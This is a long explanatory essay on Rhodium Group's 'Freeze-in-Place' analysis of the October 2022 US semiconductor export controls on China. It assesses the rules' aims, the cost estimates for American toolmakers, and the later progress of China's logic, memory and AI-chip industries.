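# Rhodium Group's "Freeze-in-Place" analysis of the October 2022 US chip controls on China

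## What did the October 2022 rules restrict, and what did Rhodium say they were for?

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued rules that restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and American help in making them. The rules covered China as a whole, whereas earlier controls on chip technology had mostly depended on who the buyers were or how they planned to use the goods.

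Later that month, the research firm Rhodium Group published *Freeze-in-Place*, a note that explained the rules, inferred what Washington wanted from them, estimated what they would cost American toolmakers, and forecast how allies and Beijing would react. Reva Goujon, a director at Rhodium, co-wrote it in cooperation with Jan-Peter Kleinhans of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank. Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) returned to the subject in *All In* a year later, when Washington revised the rules. The 2022 note's title comes from its central claim that the United States meant to hold China's chip industry at the level it had already reached.

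### How a chip is made

Engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches, using specialised software, most of it American. A factory, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and inspect the result. Many chip designers, including Nvidia, own no fabs. They pay foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, which are fabs that make other companies' chips.

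The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and names it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning denser, more advanced chips. At 22nm, transistors could still lie flat on the silicon ("planar"), but from 16nm or 14nm onwards, chipmakers build part of each transistor upright as a fin, a design called FinFET. Logic chips perform calculations, DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND stores data for the long term. Makers increase NAND's capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells.

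Debates about China focus mostly on lithography, the printing step. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and none has gone to China. Chinese fabs rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength prints coarser features. A fab can print finer features with these machines by printing a single layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, tends to fall.

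Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American, sell much of the equipment used alongside the leading lithography machines, which American companies do not make. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen wrote that no advanced fab anywhere could do without American technology. After buying equipment, fabs often still need the supplier's engineers on site to give advice, find faults and carry out repairs, and a government can forbid those visits.

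### The three controls

BIS put AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models, under a performance test with two parts. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for sale to China if it met both of these conditions:

- bits per operation × TOPS ≥ 4,800, where TOPS means trillions of operations per second;
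- data transfer to and from other chips, leaving out volatile memory, ≥ 600 gigabytes per second.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can do both, the higher score counts. The speeds are the manufacturer's advertised maximums, excluding the gains that some chips get from skipping zeros.

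Since a chip had to meet both conditions, one with a score of 8,000 and a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second would have fallen outside this control. The appendix to Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place* mentions only the transfer rate. Allen explained that BIS included the transfer rate because fast links matter when thousands of chips work together in a data centre, and much less in a games console. The test therefore restricted chips used for large-scale AI, such as Nvidia's A100, but left powerful stand-alone chips on sale. BIS also restricted less powerful chips when the seller knew that they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

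The licence requirement was almost a ban in practice, because BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". BIS also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to claim authority over accelerators that a foreign foundry made with American software or tools. This included accelerators that a Chinese company designed itself and had made in Taiwan. BIS applied a wider version of the same rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which controlled goods may go only with a licence.

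For chipmaking tools BIS worked in two ways. It listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment that needed a licence for any destination in China. It then required a licence for any item at all under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that the item would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab making any of the following:

- logic chips at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors;
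- NAND memory with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM at 18nm half-pitch or less (half-pitch is half the distance between repeating features).

These advanced-node thresholds depended on what a fab made, so the same etching machine might need a licence for a fab making 14nm chips but not for one making 28nm chips. Many tools are used for both kinds of production, as Rhodium Group noted of DUV lithography, and it expected some suppliers to restrict sales more than the law required. A seller who did not know what a fab made needed a licence for a broad range of equipment, materials and software. Anyone supplying parts to a Chinese company that was trying to build certain chipmaking tools also needed a licence.

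BIS treated foreign-owned fabs more leniently. It would judge licence applications case by case if the fab's owner was headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, and SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC soon had one-year licences for their plants in China.

The restriction on "US persons" regulated people in order to cover goods that the other controls could not, those made abroad with too little American technology to fall under US jurisdiction. Existing law already required Americans to obtain a licence before giving "support" to foreign weapons of mass destruction, but generally only if they knew of the connection. BIS now gave notice that work on advanced chips in China "could involve" such support, whether or not the person could tell where the chips would end up. It required a licence for shipping, transmitting or transferring items to advanced fabs, for facilitating any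 of this, and for "servicing any item not subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, the body of US export law) for use there. The restriction applied to US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. It did not stop a Dutch or Japanese engineer working for a non-American company from servicing the same machines, an omission noted in an analysis for Lawfare, a law and security website.

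BIS phased in the package. The tool controls took effect on October 7, the US persons rule on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21.

### Four objectives and a borrowed speech

BIS justified all this on military and human rights grounds. China, it wrote, was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. Its stated aim was to "limit" China's ability to obtain the chips and the means of making them, which leaves open how far. Rhodium Group tried to be more exact and named four policy objectives:

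1. slow China's progress in high-performance computing for possible military uses;
2. "freeze in place" China's semiconductor industry, by cutting off design software and manufacturing equipment;
3. make it easier to blacklist Chinese organisations;
4. compel foreign partners to follow the American lead.

Blacklisting was to work through the Unverified List, a register of buyers whose honesty US officials have been unable to check. A Chinese company on the list would have 60 days to show that its purchases had no military use, or it could expect to be moved to the Entity List. BIS added 31 names to the Unverified List on the same day as the chip rules, including YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND memory, and the toolmaker Naura. The US also put pressure on foreign partners by applying the rules to their companies and implicitly threatening to extend that reach if they adopted no controls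 of their own. Blacklisting Chinese companies and pressing foreign partners are both means to the first two objectives.

"Freeze-in-Place" uses "freeze" for China's chip industry, but for high-performance computing it uses "slow" and, in its appendix, "impair". Growth in Chinese AI computing after 2022 would not alone contradict Rhodium's reading; it would have to be compared with how fast AI computing would have grown without the controls. A freeze is a stronger claim and easier to check, since it implies a level that Chinese fabs should not pass.

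The idea of a freeze predated the October 2022 rules. In a speech on technology strategy on September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Washington had long followed a "sliding scale", on the premise that it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan named no process node, but Reuters had reported a few days earlier that the Commerce Department planned to stop American toolmakers from equipping Chinese fabs for logic chips below 14nm. In *Running Target*, a note from later in September, Rhodium Group inferred from the speech and the report that the White House wanted to "freeze China's capabilities in place at 14nm", although the controls that the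 United States shared with other countries were then aimed at 5nm and below.

The inference was sound. Three weeks after the speech, the rules set the logic threshold at 16/14nm. The same September note had identified restrictions on US persons as a powerful tool that BIS might use. The Lawfare analysis also used the word "freeze" for logic chips, and CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* also treated Sullivan's remark as the key to the change in strategy.

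Suppose that the leading foundries move from 5nm to 3nm and then to 2nm, along the sequence of nodes 14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2nm. Under a sliding scale of two generations, the best technology open to China moves from 10nm to 7nm to 5nm, and the gap stays at two. With the line fixed at 14nm, the gap grows from three generations to four, then five, even if Washington doesn't tighten the rules, because everyone else keeps advancing. The same holds for accelerators, where a score of 4,800 was near the top of the market in 2022 and would look modest a few years later. Allen reported that the administration intended to hold its benchmarks constant for this reason, but in October 2023 it changed the thresholds to close loopholes, as The China Project's *The latest U.S. chip export controls* recorded.

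Export controls limit only what foreigners may sell, so a freeze at 14nm depends on China being unable to advance without their help. In September, Rhodium Group listed this among the White House's "still untested" assumptions. It had a specific reason for doubt, since SMIC was reportedly already using DUV machines to produce chips below 10nm. If the freeze was meant to stop Chinese fabs from making any chips more advanced than 14nm, it had failed before it began. Rhodium answered that there is a big difference between developing prototypes and producing advanced chips at scale. That is fair, because multi-patterning raises costs and lowers yield, but it means the rules could at most freeze volume production, and Chinese fabs seldom publish their volume or yield.

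### Freeze or push back?

Allen thought "freeze" understated the aim of the rules. At CSIS, he argued that the United States was trying to "actively degrade" China's technology below its current level. SMIC had reached mass production at 14nm only in 2022, eight years after Intel, and the rules now denied that production line even older, less advanced American equipment. Without spare parts and support teams, the line might have to slow down or stop. Allen concluded that Washington was trying to put it out of business, along with YMTC's most advanced NAND plants. CSIS's 2023 sequel, *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, said that leading Chinese firms, including SMIC and YMTC, had "all been set back years".

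If the aim was a freeze, SMIC's 14nm line should have kept running without expanding or improving much, whereas if the aim was to degrade, it should have decayed. The wording of the rules better supports Allen's reading. The logic threshold is 16/14nm *or less*, so it covers the chips SMIC had just learned to make, not only more advanced ones. BIS also restricted servicing and made no general exception for maintaining existing Chinese plants, though one might expect such an exception in a policy meant only as a freeze.

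The analysts disagree less than their wording suggests, though. Rhodium Group itself called the rules "a loaded weapon to strangle China's indigenous technology development", which implies more than a standstill. It also noted that memory fabs have to upgrade regularly to stay competitive. By its count, memory made up 90% of China's leading-edge capacity, so a freeze would eventually have set most of that industry back.

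Rhodium Group wrote that the impact of the rules "depends on how they are applied". BIS could apply them only to Chinese-owned fabs or extend them to the Korean and Taiwanese plants in China that had one-year licences. It could grant licences freely or hardly at all. Some observers expected leniency because BIS was short of staff and technical expertise. BIS itself forecast only about 1,700 extra applications a year, some 1,600 of them for advanced chips and computers. Rhodium expected a far larger workload but still leaned towards predicting strict enforcement. It argued that an under-resourced agency could punish a few well-known companies to scare others into complying, and that tension over Taiwan and the mood in American politics also made strictness more likely. It called a tightening that reached foreign-owned fabs "highly plausible", and gave separate ranges of cost estimates for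 narrow and broad application of the rules.

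## How did Rhodium estimate the cost, and did tool sales fall?

*Freeze-in-Place* gives all its dollar estimates as sales that American toolmakers would lose. Rhodium Group estimated a loss of $1.4–3 billion a year if Washington restricted only Chinese-owned fabs, and $4.6–5.2 billion if it also restricted foreign-owned plants in China, chiefly the Samsung and SK Hynix plants that had one-year licences. The lower range was 9–19% of the American companies' sales in China and about 3–6% of their sales worldwide, a loss Rhodium thought many of the companies could tolerate.

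The note does not estimate Chinese chipmakers' lost revenue, but the figures it uses show that the rules hit a small part of China's chip industry that was investing heavily. Chinese-owned fabs at or below 22nm had only 8.8% of China's wafer capacity (the number of wafers its fabs can process). Yet Rhodium Group expected them to account for 24% of the country's spending on tools in 2022, probably because they were expanding and advanced tools cost more.

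Rhodium expected memory makers to suffer most, since nearly all the memory capacity that China was adding would meet the advanced-node thresholds. It cited memory's 90% share of leading-edge capacity, against 10% for logic, as evidence that Chinese companies were much more competitive in memory. The 90% is probably memory's share of all advanced capacity in China. It can hardly be the Chinese-owned share of advanced memory capacity, because Rhodium says in the same note that foreign-owned fabs command most of the market in both memory and logic. Rhodium does not specify whether it counted every fab in China or only the Chinese-owned ones. If it counted every fab, the Korean plants would account for much of the 90%, and the figure would be weaker evidence that Chinese companies were competitive in memory.

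### Two ways to count lost sales

Rhodium's top-down method began with the toolmakers' accounts. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment, had sold $16.2 billion worth of goods and services in China, according to their latest annual reports. Rhodium assumed that fabs bought tools in proportion to their wafer capacity, so it multiplied those sales by the share of capacity that the rules might affect:

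- Chinese-owned fabs at or below 22nm: $16.2 billion × 8.8% = $1.4 billion;
- all fabs in China at or below 22nm: $16.2 billion × 32% = $5.2 billion.

The bottom-up method began with the fabs' spending, using data from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers. Rhodium multiplied that spending by the American companies' market share. It did not print the share, but its results imply about 60%. For 2022 the sums were:

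- Chinese-owned fabs at or below 22nm: $5.1 billion × 60% = $3.1 billion;
- all fabs in China at or below 22nm: $7.6 billion × 60% = $4.6 billion.

The same calculation for 2023 gave $2.8 billion and $4.7 billion.

For Chinese-owned fabs, the bottom-up estimate is about twice the top-down one because their share of spending was much larger than their share of capacity. Foreign-owned fabs had the opposite pattern in 2022, with about 23% of capacity but only 12% of expected spending. That result depends heavily on the year, since SEMI data show that foreign-owned fabs at or below 22nm spent $9.9 billion in 2021 and only $2.5 billion in 2022. If Rhodium had used 2021 spending, its bottom-up estimate for all fabs would have been about $9 billion, so the range of $4.6–5.2 billion looks more precise than it was.

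Rhodium set its cutoff at 22nm rather than the rules' 16/14nm because 22nm was the last planar node, so a fab that upgraded from it would have to adopt FinFET and come under the rules. This cutoff also includes tools that a fab might buy just to make more 22nm chips, which the rules mostly allowed.

Rhodium acknowledged that its estimates were rough. In its top-down method, it ignored differences in tool spending between older and newer nodes and assumed that American companies would otherwise have kept their share of the Chinese market. These companies' China revenue also included some business unrelated to chipmaking tools. Most suppliers had order backlogs of more than a year, so they could sell a blocked tool to someone else. In other respects the estimates were too low, because Rhodium left out lost sales of chemicals and other materials, the cost of reorganising supply chains, and the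 possibility that nervous suppliers might refuse legal orders.

### What the toolmakers expected to lose

The three largest American toolmakers published their own forecasts within six weeks of the rules. On October 12, Applied Materials (2022) expected to lose about $400 million in sales, give or take $150 million, in a quarter with less than three weeks left. The actual loss was about $280 million. On its *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), the company then forecast a loss of up to $2.5 billion for the year to October 2023. It hoped to reduce this to $1.5–2 billion, depending partly on licences and on how its customers changed their plans.

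Lam expected to lose $2–2.5 billion in 2023, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. The figure in KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) was $600–900 million, before any resale of the blocked tools to other customers. Rhodium's top-down table has an estimate for each company, so the two sets of figures can stand side by side:

| Company | Rhodium Group, Chinese-owned fabs | Rhodium Group, all fabs in China | Company's own forecast for 2023 |
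|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $0.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.5–2 billion (up to $2.5 billion before mitigation) |
| Lam Research | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $2–2.5 billion |
| KLA | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6–0.9 billion |

With Applied's lower range, the companies' forecasts add up to $4.1–5.4 billion. This is more than Rhodium's highest figure for the narrow scenario, $3.1 billion, and close to its estimate for all fabs in China. The narrow scenario is the right comparison because Lam was describing restrictions on "certain domestic Chinese customers", and the Korean plants had their licences.

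Lam's forecast was at least four times Rhodium's top-down figure for the company. One likely reason is that the top-down method applied the same percentage to every toolmaker, regardless of what it sold and to whom. Memory makers bought 52% of the systems Lam sold that quarter, and Rhodium expected memory to be hit hardest.

Toolmakers' caution may explain more of the gap. At a market share of 60%, American companies could lose $4.1 billion only if Chinese-owned fabs had planned to spend about $6.8 billion on the affected production, but Rhodium's 2023 projection was $4.6 billion. Either those fabs had bigger plans than the SEMI data showed, or the toolmakers were also holding back sales that the rules allowed. KLA held back some of these sales. Export Compliance Daily's *KLA Said It Got 'Clarification' on US Chip Controls* (2023) reported that by April 2023 the company had obtained "clarification"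 from the US government and could resume some shipments that it had excluded. Rhodium had warned of such an overreaction but did not estimate its size.

### China bought more tools

Tool sales to China boomed after the October 2022 controls, although Lam's chief financial officer had expected that month that its China revenue would be "significantly lower" the next year. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen combined the accounts of Applied, Lam and KLA and found that their China revenue grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is his estimate). The leading Dutch and Japanese toolmakers also did better in China than in the rest of the world.

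The boom continued after 2024. Lam earned about $1.5 billion in China in the quarter to September 2022, or 30% of its revenue. Four years later the quarterly figure was $2.89 billion, or 35%, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). China's share varied widely in between, from 43% in September 2025 to 26% in June 2026.

Applied's China revenue was $1.33 billion in the quarter to October 2022, or 20% of sales, according to TelecomLead's *Applied Materials expects $2.5 bn hit from China export curb*. (TelecomLead labels the figure as annual, but its regional figures add up to the quarter's revenue.) In the quarter Applied reported in August 2026, China accounted for 28% of its $9.12 billion revenue, or about $2.6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). China's share had fallen from 35% a year earlier, but the dollar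 amount had hardly changed because total revenue had grown by about 25%. In the following quarter, Applied's revenue rose 53% on demand from AI, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

Rhodium's bottom-up table instead projected that all fabs in China would spend $15.4 billion on tools in 2023, 29% less than in 2022. Allen's market data imply that this was far too low. Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the equipment sold worldwide in 2023 and 9.6% of the equipment bought in China. If they sold nearly everything at home, China must have bought about a third of the world's tools. For a third to equal only $15.4 billion, the world market would have had to shrink to $46 billion, roughly half of what Lam reported for 2022. Lam's pessimistic forecast for 2023 was a fall of just over 20%, which would have made China's third about $24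 billion.

### Stockpiling

Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a December 2024 note, reported "historic" sales by foreign toolmakers in China over the previous two years and used Chinese customs data to examine what the fabs had bought. Between early 2022 and early 2024, the average price of a lithography system imported into China rose by more than 200%, while the global average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20%.

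General price rises therefore explain little of the increase. If prices rose by a fifth and the average import cost three times as much, a 2.5-fold increase remains, and Rhodium attributed most of that to a shift towards more advanced machines. Rhodium also considered whether ASML had charged Chinese buyers more, but found that this could explain only a small part of the rise. China took about 90% of ASML's non-EUV systems in early 2024, so a large markup there would have pushed up the global average price too.

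The fabs had good reason to buy quickly, because Washington had indicated that it would update the controls every year and a tool that was legal one year might be banned the next. Average import prices peaked in the second half of 2023, as the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions, and then levelled off. Prices rose most steeply in Shanghai and Guangdong, where SMIC and Huawei's partners were building advanced production lines.

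The rules depended on what a fab made, so some buyers also put a fab that officially made older chips next to an advanced one and joined the two with a "wafer bridge". Equipment bought for the first could then serve the second. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still digesting earlier purchases. CSIS took this as a sign that many of the tools had not yet been installed.

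American companies also changed where they shipped from. According to CSIS, the top three sold 1.6 times as much chipmaking equipment in China in 2021 as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the change had begun as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from American soil. US export statistics alone would therefore have made the Chinese market look much weaker than it was for these companies. The companies kept the revenue, but some of the manufacturing jobs went to places such as Singapore and Malaysia, a loss that Rhodium's estimates of lost sales could not include.

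### Factories for older chips

The toolmakers mostly credited the boom to China's investment in mature nodes, the older technology that cars, appliances and industrial machines use. The October 2022 rules largely left this market alone. In spring 2023, Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* calculated that within three to five years China would add capacity for 900,000 wafers a month at 50–180nm, nearly as much as the 1.1 million planned in the rest of the world. A year later, the group's *Thin Ice* put China's share of world production of chips of 28nm and above at 31%, up from 17% in 2015, and its share of the planned expansion at 55%.

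Chinese mature-node production was thus growing long before the controls. CSIS thought China would probably have built the new fabs anyway, and that the controls changed which tools it bought more than how much it bought. On this view, China bought fewer advanced tools and more older ones, while the advanced tools went to fabs in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. ASML's finance chief made a similar point to investors, saying that the company forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of where the fabs are.

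It is hard to tell how much of the boom came from each cause, because a tool suitable for 28nm chips is often suitable for more advanced ones. The split affects later sales, since stockpiled tools replace future purchases, while a new factory needs servicing and upgrades. In December 2024, Rhodium Group predicted that the "sales bonanza" would quickly fade if allies tightened their own controls. The 2026 figures from Lam and Applied show no collapse, which suggests that the boom was more than a rush to buy early. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese fabs still had reason to buy early for fear of further rules.

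### A loss compared with what?

The toolmakers may still have lost sales. Their lost sales are the difference between what they sold and what they would have sold without the rules. If American toolmakers would have sold $25 billion of equipment in China but sold only $22 billion, they lost $3 billion in sales, even though $22 billion is well above the $16.2 billion that Rhodium started from. Applied reported its $280 million loss in a quarter of record revenue. Lam told investors in 2026 that licensing rules were reducing its sales in China, although its revenue there was nearly twice what it had been in 2022.

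Rhodium's baseline projected that Chinese demand for tools would shrink, but it grew. The narrow range for lost sales was probably too low as a forecast of the orders that the rules would block, judging by the companies' own forecasts. As a forecast of the overall effect on revenue, it may even have had the wrong sign for 2023 and 2024, because both methods subtracted the blocked orders without adding the orders that customers placed early because they feared further controls. Rhodium was right that the toolmakers could bear the cost, which was what mattered most to investors.

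Because Rhodium assumed constant market shares, neither method could capture the slower cost of losing sales to Chinese toolmakers. These companies supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 by CSIS's count, or 15% by that of the research firm Bernstein. By 2026 their share was about 23%, according to data from the Chinese research firm Ijiwei reported by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* for South Korea's *Electronic Times*. In a market of constant size, a rise from 9.6% to 23% would cut foreign suppliers' sales by about 15%, which is within the 9–19% that Rhodium expected American companies to lose directly from the rules. The three counts may not be fully comparable, and the controls are only part of the cause. China had set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, and in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers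 had more than 800 people working to remove American technology.

Nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly failed to keep up (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*).

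## Did Chinese chipmaking and AI computing stop advancing?

### Logic chips

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose 7nm-class processor SMIC made using DUV machines and multi-patterning. Huawei designs its own chips, and TSMC made many of them until US controls ended that business in late 2020. SMIC had begun shipping 7nm chips in 2022, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A processor in a flagship phone is well past the prototype stage, so the freeze at 14nm had failed for phone chips within a year of the rules.

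Goujon and Kleinhans did not find this surprising. They pointed out in November 2023 that TSMC's first 7nm processes had used no EUV machines either, and that in 2019 Apple sold more than 116 million phones with chips made that way. They thought SMIC could probably make small phone chips in volume too, if it could get spare parts and keep its machines serviced. They expected AI accelerators to be much harder to make because those chips are bigger.

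Their example takes a 12-inch wafer with 20 random defects, each of which ruins one chip:

- Apple's A13 phone chip (98 mm²): 600 fit on the wafer and 580 work, a yield of 97%;
- Nvidia's A100 AI accelerator (826 mm²): 66 fit on the wafer and 46 work, a yield of 70%.

The gap in yield widens as defects increase. With 60 defects, some would hit chips that were already ruined, so subtracting one chip per defect would overstate the loss. The expected yield is about e^(−defects/chips), which gives 90% for the phone chip and 40% for the accelerator. SMIC's extra printing passes add defects, so they lower the yield of AI chips far more than that of phone chips.

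Huawei seems to have designed around the problem. Its best accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 mm² each. TSMC had reportedly made many of these pieces. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, thinks yield was the likely reason.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is now N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner took the chip apart and found that it packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a refinement of TSMC's 7nm technology. The basic building blocks of its logic are 9.5% smaller in each dimension than on SMIC's previous process, or about 18% smaller in area. SMIC makes the chip without EUV, but the process is more complex and costs more than N6. The chip performs like Android flagships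 from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than that core on one watt.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also found that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm nodes. According to Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and SMIC's next process will increase that density by only about 20%.

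SMIC does not publish its yields. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that they would be too low for N+3 to be viable for large AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei is making the Ascend 950 on N+3 anyway. The yields may still be low, since a company with no access to a better foundry may accept a lot of waste.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) gives a low and a high case for 2027. In the low case, Huawei gets a quarter of China's 7nm capacity for AI chips and enough working silicon for about 1.2 million Ascends. In the high case, it gets half the capacity at a 50% yield, enough for more than 6 million. The high case has about five times as many Ascends with only twice the capacity, so the low case implies a yield of roughly 20%. Even the 50% yield is below the 70% in the 2023 illustration.

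Volume is small by world standards. TSMC's capacity below 7nm alone is more than 11 times the 7nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei, according to the same August 2026 report. But SMIC as a whole is thriving. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that it ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third. These figures cover all of SMIC's nodes, and its co-chief executive credited much of the latest growth to power, memory and controller chips, so they are weak evidence of 7nm output. Still, they don't suggest the decline that Allen thought Washington wanted.

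SMIC has introduced three versions of a 7nm-class process since 2022, while TSMC and Samsung have started shifting most of their advanced capacity to 2nm and below. That resembles a freeze, though at about one node more advanced than Rhodium described. The October 2022 rules explain only part of this, because China had no EUV machines before they took effect either.

### Memory chips

Rhodium Group's worst misjudgement was about YMTC. In spring 2023, it wrote that the controls had knocked the company "out of the competitive 3D NAND flash memory market", just as its share of world sales was approaching 5%. The Chinese state had given YMTC $7 billion in support, but Rhodium thought money would do little to replace American tools and software.

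By November of that year, Goujon and Kleinhans were citing a new YMTC memory chip as evidence of how fast Chinese companies were advancing. In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC had 13% of the world market, and Rhodium Group now describes it as a rival to the largest producers. Memory prices have risen sharply because of AI, which has helped YMTC's revenue, but they have risen for its competitors too, so prices alone can't explain why its share more than doubled.

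The way NAND is made is a better explanation. Stacking more layers depends more on etching and deposition than on advanced lithography, and Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC are strongest in those two steps. After the United States put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, the company worked more closely with local suppliers, which have reportedly provided over half its tools. With enough money, YMTC could therefore work around the controls by buying local tools, an option SMIC did not have. Rhodium still calls the listing a "heavy blow", and YMTC might have grown faster without it.

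CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, was left off the Entity List when Washington added 140 other companies in December 2024. Its share of the world's DRAM capacity has risen from 10% in 2024 to over 16%, and Rhodium puts its ordinary products two to three years behind the best. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of Huawei's top phones, made on a process roughly one generation older than the one used for the Samsung memory in others. CXMT's process is finer than the 18nm threshold in the October 2022 rules.

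CXMT is much further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside a processor. AI accelerators need HBM because ordinary memory supplies data more slowly than they can process it. The December 2024 rules banned sales of HBM2E and newer versions to China. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses HBM2E. Rhodium Group noted that no Chinese company could make HBM2E at the time, so Huawei would have to rely on its stockpile until one could.

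Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the ban, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT plans to mass-produce HBM3 this year. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, but Rhodium says CXMT has yet to prove it can deliver.

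### The rules for AI chips

The October 2022 test for AI accelerators was easy to get round because it covered only chips that reached limits on both computing power and the speed of their link to other chips. Nvidia's A100 has a computing score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations a second multiplied by 16 bits), which is over the limit of 4,800. Within months Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, which had the same score but needed no licence because Nvidia had slowed its link to below 600 gigabytes per second. Chinese buyers lost some speed when many chips worked together, but no computing power on any single chip.

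In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (score divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The A100's density is 4,992/826, or 6.04. Without the density test, a company could have replaced one A100 with three small chips scoring 1,700 each. Goujon and Kleinhans took the change as a message to chip designers: "don't even bother" making a special version for China, because BIS would ban it too.

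BIS also put two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, on the Entity List. Biren's BR100 scored 16,384 on paper, slightly more than Nvidia's H100, but Biren needed a foundry such as TSMC to make it. In 2023, China could design competitive accelerators but had nowhere to manufacture them.

In January 2026, Washington changed its policy to allow licensed sales to China of the H200, which matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory. The licences have not restored Nvidia's business there. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that US regulators require Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A buyer can hardly satisfy both requirements. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre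 market.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad, because the rules restricted chip sales but not remote use. BIS closed this gap in November 2026. The new rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips were likely to reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. It is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

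Smuggling has been another large source of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

### What Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The memory in the 2026 chips shows how tight the supply of HBM has become:

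- 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM;
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of the total thus depends on foreign HBM. Huawei has assigned the chips with slower memory to processing prompts, because this requires more calculation and less data traffic than generating answers.

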